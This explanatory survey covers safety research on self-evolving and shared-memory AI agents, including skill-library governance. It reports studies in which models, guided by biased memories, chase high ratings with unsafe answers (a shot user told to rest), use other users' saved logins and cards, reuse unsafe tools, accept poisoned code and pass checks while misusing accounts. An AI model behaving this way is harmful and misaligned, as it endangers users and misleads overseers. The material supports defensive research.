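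In a later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven models carried out more harmful tasks than they had before gaining the experience. On a set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates were 38% and 17%. The content of the experience therefore contributed to the increase, although none of it was harmful.

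Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the records of finished tasks, which describe how to proceed but rarely when to stop. An agent that reads several of them therefore becomes more inclined to act. However, in 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases in the household test, depending on the model, the experience had mainly corrected formatting errors that used to make the agent fail, so the agent had become more competent but no more willing to do harm.

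### Shortcuts that had earned high ratings

The second failure that Shao and colleagues found in memory is closer to learning from user feedback. They gave seven models records of past conversations and the customers' satisfaction scores, and told them that a score of 90 or more counted as success. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

In one case, refunds had a 99.5% success rate in the records, and explanations of policy had 2%. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their latest order. In another case, the records showed that patients liked reassurance and resented being sent to hospital for problems that turned out to be minor. When a user then reported having been shot in the chest, the same model suggested rest, water and steady breathing, and justified this by the low scores for emergency referrals.

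None of the models gave an unsafe answer without records, but with them an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe. The warning about memory reduced this to 51.4%. The models differed widely. In one run, the automated judge marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 answers as unsafe, compared with 14 of GPT-5's, and human judges almost always agreed with it. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call an ambulance, reasoning that the low scores came from patients who had turned out not to need one.

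The researchers wrote these records themselves and made them extremely one-sided, so the experiment shows that models will follow a biased record, but not how often ordinary use would produce one. Ordinary use could plausibly bias a record because patients who die after false reassurance can't leave a rating, while those who go to hospital needlessly can complain.

To see whether an agent could develop such a bias on its own, Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with the model Qwen2.5-72B playing both sides. They tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

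This is weak evidence about real customers. It comes from one simulation with ten test requests, and it is unclear how the simulated customers judged the agent, because the scoring prompt printed in the paper is for a different situation, in which a drone buyer gives high marks only to a seller who lies. Still, the result suggests that a memory can change an agent's norms abruptly, so an operator can't count on seeing a slow trend first.

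### Results from eleven newer models

Shanghai AI Laboratory repeated these tests on models available by January 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for each model, and the averages below are calculated from them. Some researchers worked on both studies, so this is an update, not an independent replication.

| Area | Unsafe answers, no memory | With memory | With memory and a safety warning |
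|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Newer models were therefore still generally vulnerable. More than half of the unsafe sales answers would probably have occurred even without memory, which is why the comparison without memory matters. The warning helped little in customer service, and two models gave more unsafe sales answers with it than without it.

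Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any area, with or without memory. So the failure isn't inevitable, but this result doesn't show that the model is safe in general. The same model became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' browser test and did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests of tools.

In those tests, agents first wrote a tool for one task and later faced a similar but more sensitive task. Depending on the model, they reused an unsafe tool in 24% to 56% of 25 cases. They also accepted 82% to 95% of 371 public code projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 40% and 86%. When warned about unsafe code, it accepted only 3% of the malicious projects but still reused unsafe tools in 40% of cases. This may be because malicious code is dangerous anywhere, whereas a reused tool may be dangerous only in its new setting. Shao and colleagues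 describe an agent that wrote a tool to make two folders of test files identical. The agent later chose the same tool to update one file on a live system, where it would have deleted all the other settings.

Drift can also make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often on all four. For the weakest model the rate fell from 53% to 33%, but for two others the difference was a single page. The researchers attribute the improvement to the many Moltbook posts that discussed security. Nobody had approved these new norms either, although an operator could at least read the file and restore the old one.

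### From one agent's experience to pooled feedback

The agents in these experiments learned from their own work, records the researchers had written, simulated customers, or other agents' posts. None learned from the pooled feedback of real users, so applying the results to a shared system is an inference. Pooling could make the problem better or worse.

Pooling feedback gives any one event less weight. A single well-rated refund changed the simulated agent, but in a large service it would be one rating among thousands. But a large service will also have many such events, and if people generally like refunds, or dislike being interrupted, every round of feedback pushes the agent in the same direction.

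A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a small push can add up. Suppose a shared agent is meant to ask for confirmation before it deletes files, but skips this step in 5% of sessions. Users like the faster sessions, and mistakes are rare, so each update raises the odds of skipping by 20%. The odds are the chance of skipping divided by the chance of asking, so after n updates

odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.2^n

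| Updates | Sessions in which the agent skips confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 24.6% |
| 16 | 49.3% |
| 17 | 53.9% |
| 30 | 92.6% |

The agent passes half of all sessions at the 17th update. That would take 17 days with nightly updates, or about three and a half days with Composer's five-hour cycle.

Steady growth in the odds is a simplification, but it has some theoretical support. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) describes Börgers and Sarin's result that a simple model of reinforcement learning leads to the replicator equation from evolutionary biology when payoffs are small. Under this equation, if one option always earns more than another by the same margin, its odds grow at a constant rate. In a real system the margin would change, for example if users began losing files and complaining.

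A fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement would stop the drift most reliably. For example, if the software blocks every deletion until the user clicks a button, the agent can't skip that step, even if users give it high ratings for trying to.

A reference test set can also work, but the result depends on which version each update is compared with. Suppose the operator blocks any update that raises the skipping rate by more than five percentage points. No single update in this example raises it by more than 4.6 points, so comparing each update with the previous version, as SkillClaw does overnight, would block none of them. Comparing each update with the original approved version would block the fifth, when the rate reaches 11.6%.

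Human approval helps only if the reviewer can see what is changing. If an update changes the model's weights, the reviewer would need a chart of how often the agent has skipped confirmation since the original version. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change, keeping known safe versions to return to, and testing safety before each update goes live. They also want a person to review any attempt to change the agent's goals or safety constraints. But in this example no update looks like an attempt to change either, so the operator would also have to decide how much accumulated change should trigger a review.

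### When the agent changes what users want

So far the users' preferences have stayed the same while the agent changed, but an agent can also influence the preferences it later learns from. Suppose most users at first want it to ask before deleting files. After a month with an agent that rarely asks, some will find the question annoying and rate it down. Users who still want to be asked may have left, and new users have only used an agent that rarely asks. The operator now has honest ratings against asking, which the agent's earlier behaviour helped to produce.

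Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model allows a person's reward function to change, including through the system's actions, whereas an ordinary decision model uses one fixed reward function to score every outcome.

Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would at first score this at −100, but once converted he scores each further conspiracy theory at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later scores outweigh the initial loss. It doesn't have to intend to manipulate him, since converting him earns the most reward.

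Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him here. But if Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same method would keep him one, and even draw him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new feedback may not help, because someone the system has already influenced may sincerely ask for more of the same.

They compared eight ways to decide whose judgement should count, including the person's current, original and final preferences. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or was too cautious to be practical. The strictest allows only behaviour that every version of the person considers at least as good as having no AI system, which for Bob rules out everything except leaving him alone.

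These are constructed examples, so they prove that each method can fail, but not how often. They also concern one person, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could be adapted to a group's changing preferences.

### How a group could lock in a belief

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loop between one AI model and many users in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They define lock-in as a set of ideas or values becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They hypothesise that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them.

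In their mathematical model, each user gathers independent evidence about some quantity and also consults the AI, which learns from all the users. The users treat the AI's answer as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it, so they count their own beliefs twice. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. The group locks in a false belief when

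(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side measures how much confidence returns to the users after passing through the AI. When it exceeds 1, this recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed this threshold.

Whether a service with millions of users crosses this threshold depends on how the AI combines their beliefs. If the AI averages them, each user's weight is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI's belief more than their own, however many users there are. The danger comes from treating each contributor as independent evidence when the AI has already influenced them all.

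Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. In each round, everyone consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's own views. On all four topics, the group converged towards one end of the range of opinion. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show whether real people would trust it that much.

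For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues measured how varied users' messages on moral, political and religious subjects were in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. A further analysis of individual heavy users found declines on all six measures of variety, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers consider this early evidence because other changes at the same time could explain it. Less varied messages also don't prove that users had adopted false beliefs, or that the models had learned those beliefs from them.

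### When a fixed rule becomes outdated

Freezing an agent's norms would prevent drift, but the norms may stop making sense. Suppose the firm adds a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days. Asking before every deletion would then prevent little harm but still interrupt everyone. An old reference test would block an agent that had sensibly stopped asking, so the operator has to update the rule and the test together.

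When Zhao and colleagues let agents store their refusals of harmful tasks as well as their successes, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests.

Fixed rules therefore suit actions that are hard to undo and whose harm users may not notice in time, such as sending confidential data outside the firm. An agent can adapt more freely on matters such as report length, where users see the result and can easily change it back.

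The difficult cases are those where users start giving low ratings when the agent follows a rule. Low ratings for confirmation questions might mean that the recycle bin has made them unnecessary, or that users have got used to an agent that doesn't ask. An operator could randomly assign some users to an agent that always asks and others to one that rarely does, then compare their ratings after a few months. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are well placed to run randomised studies of this kind. If only the second group has come to dislike the questions, the agent has probably changed what those users want. The operator would still have to decide which group's preferences should set the rule.

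## Sharing lessons without sharing users' data: FederatedSkill, ShareMem and MemClaw

To find out why a shared agent has changed, an operator needs records of what its users did, and those records contain things that users would not show each other. Turning one user's session into a lesson for everyone can also expose such things. *Entity-Collision* (2026) documents a bug in an agent's memory software that could expose private notes in this way. Alice writes a note, which only she can read, that she is meeting Mallory at 3pm at the Whitebridge. A background process then condenses the note into a short fact about the meeting and saves it without an owner. The software treats entries without an owner as shared, so Bob can find the fact by searching for "Mallory". The developers caught the bug before it affected any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copies the owner to the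 new entry.

In cross-user contamination, the later user receives something that is wrong for them. Bob receives something accurate that he had no right to see.

### Other people's notes and passwords

Mudgal and colleagues studied such leaks with synthetic users in *MemLeak* (October 2026), whose findings Lin, Hao and colleagues summarise in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). The leaks came from pooled retrieval, in which the system searches everyone's entries together and can return one that belongs to somebody else. The operator can prevent this by giving each user a separate store, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owns the results before the agent sees them. All three rely on a correct record of ownership, which the background process in Alice's case had lost.

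*GateMem* (2026) tested shared agents in medical, office, education and household settings. Agents that searched a memory store still leaked unauthorised or deleted information. Giving the model the whole history instead often produced the best overall score for access control, forgetting and usefulness, but used a lot of computing power.

A stored entry can also let an agent into somebody's account. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, built a shared memory from 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. They measured how often the agent saw another user's login (exposure), how often it then used that login, and how often this changed the other user's account. The chance of such a change is

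P(change) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(change, given use)

For 84.7% of the apps that agents needed, another user's login was among the five notes the search returned. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes. Only a separate store for each user kept other users' logins out of the results. Yet agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 tasks with one wording of the notes, and in three of 60 with another.

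In a stress test designed to make misuse likely, So and colleagues then replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login. When the memory presented this login as the user's own, seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. For DeepSeek Flash, the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35, or 29%.

The wording of the memory strongly affected how often the agent acted in the wrong account. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which it did so.

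| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a record, with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
| As a record, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 |
| As a note on an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| As the same note, naming the owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across all seven models and two sets of tasks, naming the owner in the note cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Telling the agent to use only the current user's logins helped much less. When the records named no owner, this instruction cut DeepSeek Flash's misuse from 31 runs to 13.

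But naming the owner in the notes doesn't enforce access control. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 used the login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, respectively. The owner's name therefore has to come from the authenticated session, not a model's guess.

Tests of task success can miss this harm, or even reward it. In 29 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's check while using another user's account. In one, DeepSeek Flash bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests. A system that learns from successful sessions could store that purchase as a good example.

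### Useful facts with private details attached

Separate stores would prevent these leaks, but they would also keep colleagues' agents from exchanging information they need. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested whether agents can tell which information to share and which to withhold. They wrote 265 workplace scenarios and labelled each fact by whether the task calls for it and which users may see it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting should share that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

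They told eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to protect privacy. A single agent with access to everyone's information passed on an average of 36.8% of the facts it should have left out. When each user had a separate agent that had to ask the others for information, the figure fell to 19.0%, but the agents also gathered fewer of the facts they needed. Depending on the model, the separate agents leaked something or missed a required fact in 80% to 100% of runs.

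A leak in any of three attempts counted towards the 36.8% and 19.0%, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. Human annotators also disagreed with about a fifth of the labels for who may see a fact, which suggests some of the measured violations are matters of opinion.

Adding shared memory shifted leaks from the agents' messages to the shared store. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents sent each other fewer messages and leaked less in them, because they could read the store instead. But the share of facts that reached the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. An operator who monitored only the messages would have seen fewer leaks and missed this increase.

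The kind of fact also mattered. Acting as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts. This is a bad sign for shared skills, because they are made from the useful parts of sessions.

Filters reduce leaks, but they also limit the information agents can use. One filter that checked what an agent was about to pass on cut inappropriate disclosures from about 25% to 6%, but the share of needed facts that the agent gathered also fell, from 97% to 78%. *HEAMS* (2026) found a better trade-off with a rule that tied recall to what the task required. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 58% to 32%, and the share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 31% to 46%.

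### FederatedSkill: uploading edits instead of sessions

SkillClaw uploads each user's full trajectories to a central store. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *FederatedSkill*, keep the trajectories with the user and share only proposed changes to skills. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. Each user's agent works on its own tasks with its own skill library.
2. The model behind that agent reads a shortened record of the session and writes an edit. The edit contains the skill files to add, change or delete, a one-sentence explanation, and the score for the task. The model's instructions tell it to leave out values and identifiers specific to the task.
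3. A server collects the edits. An agent there keeps a table of which kinds of work each user's agent does reliably, is learning, does badly or can't do.
4. The server's agent updates each user's library separately, rewriting other users' skills where necessary, and logs the source and reason for every change.

The fourth step sets FederatedSkill apart from a system with one library for everyone. A skill that works for one model can confuse another, so the server uses a peer's success as evidence that a method exists but doesn't copy the text of the peer's skill.

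Yang and colleagues tested this with three users on 20 families of tasks, such as production planning and document repair. When all three agents ran the same model, the success rate was 45.8%, up from 37.4% for agents that learned alone. With three different models, it rose by 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points, or 8 to 11 more tasks solved out of 166. Some results got worse. For instance, Kimi K2.5's success rate at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50%.

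In a smaller comparison, separate libraries scored 9.8 to 12.2 points higher than a single global one, a difference of only four or five tasks out of 41. The main comparison was with agents that learned alone, not with a system that uploads trajectories. The results therefore support sharing edits over sharing nothing, but they don't show how much performance is lost by not sending the sessions to the server.

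An edited lesson can still give away a secret. Suppose a consultant's agent learns the rule "When bidding for Hillside Hospital, start 12% below last year's contract." The model may remove the hospital's name and the percentage, but the remaining advice to undercut the previous contract could be the firm's most valuable secret. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example where a research group's agent saves one member's preferred crystallography methods to a shared playbook. The methods may reveal an unpublished line of research to anyone who asks what the group is doing. A filter that looks for names, numbers and passwords would find nothing to remove from the edited bidding rule or the crystallography methods.

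Yang and colleagues report that an audit supported their privacy design. But the user's own model decides what is general enough to send, and the *PiSAs* results suggest that models often misjudge private details attached to useful ones. People could check the edits themselves, since a short skill file is much easier to read than a full trajectory. However, the consultant would have to recognise the pricing rule as a secret, and might not if everyone at the firm uses it.

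FederatedSkill also assumes that all contributors are honest. In the PoisonedEvolution experiments, an attacker had to supply sessions that led the evolver to write a harmful rule. In FederatedSkill, a dishonest contributor could write the rule directly into an edit and report a perfect score for it, and the server would have no session to check it against.

### ShareMem: common procedures, private preferences

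Hu and colleagues designed ShareMem to separate how to do a task from how a particular person likes it done. Suppose a programmer's agent learns to rename variables in the snake_case style. The shared lesson should be "look up the user's naming style before renaming variables", while "snake_case" stays in that programmer's memory.

ShareMem builds the shared collection in two stages. After a session, a model updates the user's own collection of procedures. It is told to replace specific values with general descriptions and advice on which preferences to look up. If this changes the user's collection, a second stage checks whether the shared collection should change too, and merges the new lesson with similar ones already there.

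When a new task arrives, the agent receives up to five procedures from its user's collection, the shared collection or both. It can also query preferences during the task, but the software fixes whose preferences it can read. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so an agent that asks for the wrong person's preferences can't get them from that store.

Agents using ShareMem had higher main scores than agents with only their own user's memory, for all four models on all three tests. The gains were 2.4 to 4.1 points for steps in web navigation, 1.3 to 2.5 points for personalised services such as delivery and travel, and 0.2 to 2.9 points for coding. The web test excluded the user's own experience of the same site, which made other people's experience more valuable than it might otherwise be. In the services test, agents learned only from tasks that had earned full marks, and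 operators with real customers seldom have such a reliable measure of success.

When Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' labelled preferences, every model's average results were worse than with ShareMem on both tests that included preferences. On the coding test, Gemma 4-26B scored 57.6 with ShareMem, 56.9 with only its own user's preferences, and 50.1 with everyone's preferences. Keeping preferences private therefore did not lower scores here, because other people's preferences mostly hindered the agents.

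A model still has to classify each part of a session as procedural or personal. If it misclassifies the programmer's style as a project rule, "snake_case" goes into the shared collection even though the preference store is locked.

A lesson can reveal private information even when it has been correctly generalised. "Check the traveller's dialysis schedule before booking a flight" doesn't include anyone's schedule, but members of a ten-person team who read it would learn that a colleague probably needs dialysis. The same sentence would identify nobody at a large travel company. Whether a lesson is safe to share therefore depends on who will receive it as well as on its wording.

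Lessons that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested whether agents would connect facts from different sessions and disclose a sensitive relationship that no single record stated. With all six memory systems tested, agents disclosed more when they received every stored record than when they received only the records the system had retrieved. Removing the details that linked the records reduced disclosure in some systems. A check that reads one new lesson at a time would miss such combinations.

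To measure leaks separately from task success, *Who Remembers What?* adds a layer of simulated users to established tasks.

### MemClaw: a rule for every entry

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a working service that stores memories for several organisations. Each entry records who wrote it, when, who may read it and which earlier entries it came from. An entry can be open to one agent, a fleet (a group of agents that work together) or the whole organisation.

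In the design, the service finds entries similar to a query, removes those the agent may not read, determines which are current, and adds each one's origin before returning the results. A separate rule on spreading entries allows only agents with a trust level of at least 3 to reassign an entry to another agent.

The researchers tested their own live service on 30 May 2026 and found that it broke its access rules. An agent with trust level 1 was not supposed to read another fleet's entries, but it could fetch one by supplying the entry's identifier. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only which organisation it belonged to. The team fixed the fault the next day. In a new test, level-1 agents failed to read another fleet's entry in all 36 attempts, while agents with the necessary permission succeeded every time.

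Search returned an entry that should have been off limits in 72 of 164 attempts, and missed an entry it should have found in 4 of 28. These searches used a key with access to the whole organisation, so the results may overstate what an agent with its own key could see. A separate test of 80 searches from other fleets found no leaks. The retest after the fix covered only fetching by identifier, so the evidence that search enforces fleet boundaries remains mixed.

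Margalit and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these faults, and they acknowledge that an independent test would carry more weight. Their experience is a good reason to test every way of reading an entry, because even a correct rule gives no protection on a path where the software doesn't apply it.

To test tracing, the researchers created 50 chains of four entries, each entry derived from the one before. The service recovered every chain and correctly identified the writers.

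Corrections were less reliable. When MemClaw stored two contradictory entries, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases. But a filter for near-duplicates had already rejected 206 of the 400 entries in that test. Some of these were duplicates, but contradictory entries often have similar wording too. "The billing service runs in Frankfurt" and "The billing service runs in Dublin" differ by a single word, so the filter may reject the correction and leave the outdated entry in place.

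Access rules also don't show whether an entry is true or useful. The hospital definition of "last year" could have the right author, date and fleet and still give a colleague on the same team the wrong count. Replacing old entries with newer ones doesn't solve this, because a recent mistake would overwrite an older correct answer.

### Hiding contributors or tracing them

Protecting against manipulation conflicts with protecting contributors' privacy. The independent-support check requires the operator to know who sent each lesson, but contributors may prefer that nobody can connect a lesson to them. FederatedSkill's server can identify who sent each edit but has no access to the session it came from. If the server couldn't identify senders either, one person could submit the same edit three times and make it look as if three people agreed.

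Publishing the sources would instead put users' privacy at risk. If a skill for requesting sick leave is labelled "learned from three users in the Oslo office", and only three people work there, the label identifies all of them.

As a compromise, Lin and colleagues propose that an authorised auditor should be able to trace every memory to its original sources, while people with fewer privileges may see a redacted version of the record. The record can keep the link between a lesson and its source even after the operator deletes the source's contents. This arrangement protects contributors from each other, but they still have to trust the auditor.

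Links to sources can also directly protect privacy. Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each part of a skill to the sessions that support it. If somebody deletes a session, the system removes the skills that depend on it from search until it has repaired them. These links would also help when a user asks to withdraw their data or an operator discovers that a session was poisoned.

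Another system in their survey, LinEra, uses encryption to make everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. How much this destroys depends on how many sources each memory draws on. If a memory depends on m turns of conversation and the operator deletes 1% of turns at random, the chance of losing the memory is

1 − 0.99^m

For m = 4 this is 3.9%. In LinEra's tests, deleting 1% of turns erased 3.8% of memories when the model had written them from four turns at a time, but 73.0% when it had summarised whole sessions. The score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn memories. Lessons drawn from a few identifiable sources are therefore much easier to remove cleanly. But in pooled feedback, a lesson with broad support has many sources by design, so a strict rule would delete it whenever any contributor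 withdrew.

These systems make deletion and tracing more compatible, but as Lin and colleagues describe them, none counts independent contributors while hiding their identities from everyone. An operator could divide knowledge of the contributors and their edits between two organisations. One would verify accounts and report only that an edit had support from three unrelated people, and the other would see the edit without knowing who they were. Neither organisation alone could connect a person to a lesson. But to investigate a poisoned skill, they would have to combine their records, and contributors would need assurance that this would happen only after an attack.

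## Personal, organisational and public skill libraries: who may add, change and withdraw a skill

Software can stop Bob's agent from reading Alice's notes, but people have to decide which of Alice's lessons should reach Bob. A personal skill library serves one user, an organisational library serves a firm or a group within it, and a public library is open to anyone. Promotion means moving a lesson to a wider scope, such as from one accountant to the whole finance team. AI providers already regulate parts of this process through their terms on training data and the controls they give administrators.

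### When a rating sends the whole conversation

Training a model that everyone uses is the widest form of promotion, and a user can start it with one click. Anthropic has two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one setting out the terms for business customers and the other for individual consumers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers both groups. Google has separate terms for its consumer Gemini apps and its Workspace customers.

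| Service | Does the provider train on conversations? | What feedback adds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumers | Only if the user allows it, with exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Claude, businesses | Not by default | The same, unless the firm has switched ratings off |
| ChatGPT, consumers | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
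| OpenAI's business services | Not unless the organisation opts in | For the API, the feedback button appears only after the account owner enables it |
| Gemini, consumers | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, Google still receives the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads |
| Gemini in Workspace | Not without permission | Google receives the prompt and output only if the user ticks a box, and doesn't train the models behind Workspace's AI features on feedback |

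A thumbs-down can send a provider a conversation that it would otherwise have left out of training. At a firm that uses Claude, one employee can do this with a chat that contains a client's contract. Anthropic removes the user's and customer's IDs before using the feedback, but that step alone doesn't remove the client's name from the text. Material that Claude fetched from a connected service such as Google Drive is excluded unless someone copied it into the chat.

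Google's tick box is the better design for a workplace because it lets an employee complain about an answer without handing over the document it was about. But the provider can learn much less from a rating without the conversation.

### What administrators can issue, share and remove

Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization* describes several ways a skill can spread within a firm. An owner, the most senior kind of administrator, can upload a skill that is on by default for every member, though members can switch it off. On the Enterprise plan, the owner can also restrict a skill to one group. Employees can share their own skills directly with colleagues, or submit them to the organisation's library if the owner allows it.

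The owner can require a review of each submission or leave publishing open. Team plans and Enterprise plans with automatic security scanning usually start with open publishing. The scanning is on by default where it is available. At many firms, therefore, a scan for malicious content is the only check on a skill before it joins the library, and it wouldn't detect an out-of-date expense limit. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the scan doesn't cover skills uploaded through the API or those already in the organisation when an owner turns it on.

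When a firm does require review, the reviewer sees every file and what has changed since the published version. The author can keep editing a private copy, but nobody else receives those edits until a reviewer approves them. This process has two gaps. Reviewers' own submissions enter the library without review, though they may still go through a security scan. And when an employee shares a skill directly, colleagues must switch it on themselves but then receive later versions automatically, so they may be running a version they never agreed to.

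OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes controls based mainly on roles. Administrators decide which roles may create, share or publish skills, or install them for other people. These permissions don't require a second person to check each skill. Administrators can also see how often people have used a skill in the past 30 days, change who has access to it, or delete it for everyone.

By contrast, Google's Gemini Enterprise requires administrators to approve each shared skill by default, though they can turn this requirement off, according to Google's *Manage skills*. Google's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace* explains that a Google Workspace administrator can also disable all skills at once. This would help in an emergency, but it would also disable the good skills.

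### Four lines of an expense skill

Suppose an accountant's agent has learned a skill for handling expense claims:

1. Write brief emails.
2. Send claims to Maria Keller.
3. Reject claims above €500.
4. Check that the file exists before opening it.

All four lines may be right for this accountant, but they belong in different libraries. An evolver that promoted the whole file would apply one person's email style and one team's manager to every user.

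| Line | Library | Who must approve a move |
|---|---|---|
| Brief emails | Personal | The accountant, for personal use; whoever sets the firm's house style, for wider use |
| Maria Keller | Team | The team's manager; for the whole firm, finance should replace her name with "the approver in the staff directory" |
| €500 limit | Organisational | The head of finance |
| File check | Public | Somebody entitled to release the firm's material, and then the public library's maintainer |

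The €500 line needs the most care. The sessions show that the accountant rejects larger claims, but not why. €500 may be the firm's limit, or only the most this accountant is allowed to approve. In the second case, the agent should pass larger claims to somebody more senior instead of rejecting them. More sessions wouldn't settle the question, but the head of finance could quickly answer it. Even if €500 is the firm's limit, a public skill should only tell an agent to look up its own employer's limit.

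It would be awkward to release the second line by accident. According to Google's *Allow people to share skills externally*, anyone who receives a link to a Workspace skill gets a copy of the owner's setup, including typed text, email addresses and links to files, so they would also get Keller's address.

### Who should approve a promotion?

One option is to have the user approve each change. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade whose agent can read skills and propose changes, but can't write them. The server stores each proposal and shows the user every file it would alter. When the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy, so the agent can't substitute something else. The server rejects a proposal if the skill has changed since the proposal was made, and keeps one earlier version of the skill so that the user can undo the change.

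All 55 software tests of this mechanism passed, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether confirmation improves the skills or how carefully users read the proposals. The mechanism also protects only skills, so the program that reviews past sessions can still write to the agent's long-term memory without the user's confirmation. User confirmation suits the line about brief emails, because the accountant knows their own taste best, but not the €500 limit, which the accountant has no authority to set for others.

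A second answer is to have a named reviewer approve skills. Anthropic's *Governing customizations* gives the example of a financial company, Pluto, where most employees build skills freely and share them within their group. Sharing a skill outside the group requires approval from a reviewer in that group, and the payments team can't share a skill at all without approval. This puts the decision closer to people who know the work, whereas an IT administrator can tell whether a script is dangerous but probably doesn't know who is supposed to approve expenses.

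*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) proposes doing more of the checking with validators. These are scripts inside a skill that test whether the work meets the organisation's standards. The more of a task they cover, the less human control it needs. Yahoo has deployed 87 skills built on this framework, and 67 engineers who answered a survey reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey is evidence that engineers find the skills useful, but not that validators can replace approvers. A validator could confirm that the agent checks for missing files, or block a public skill that contains an email address. It couldn't determine what the €500 means unless finance had already written the policy in a form a script can read.

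The approver should therefore be whoever has authority over the rule in its new scope. A public skill needs two approvers, because the firm has to agree to release it and the library's maintainer has to agree to accept it.

### Which skill prevails in a conflict

A firm's skill might reject claims above €500 while a salesperson's personal skill approves client dinners up to €800. One position is that the organisation's rule should always win. *Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) arranges an agent's instructions in layers, with the organisation's general rules above the skills for particular tasks, and uses software permissions to enforce the limits. The opposite position is that the more specific skill should win, because the person closest to the work knows it best. Anthropic's product allows both. Members can switch off a skill that an owner has issued to everyone, but an owner can also mark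 a published skill as "Required".

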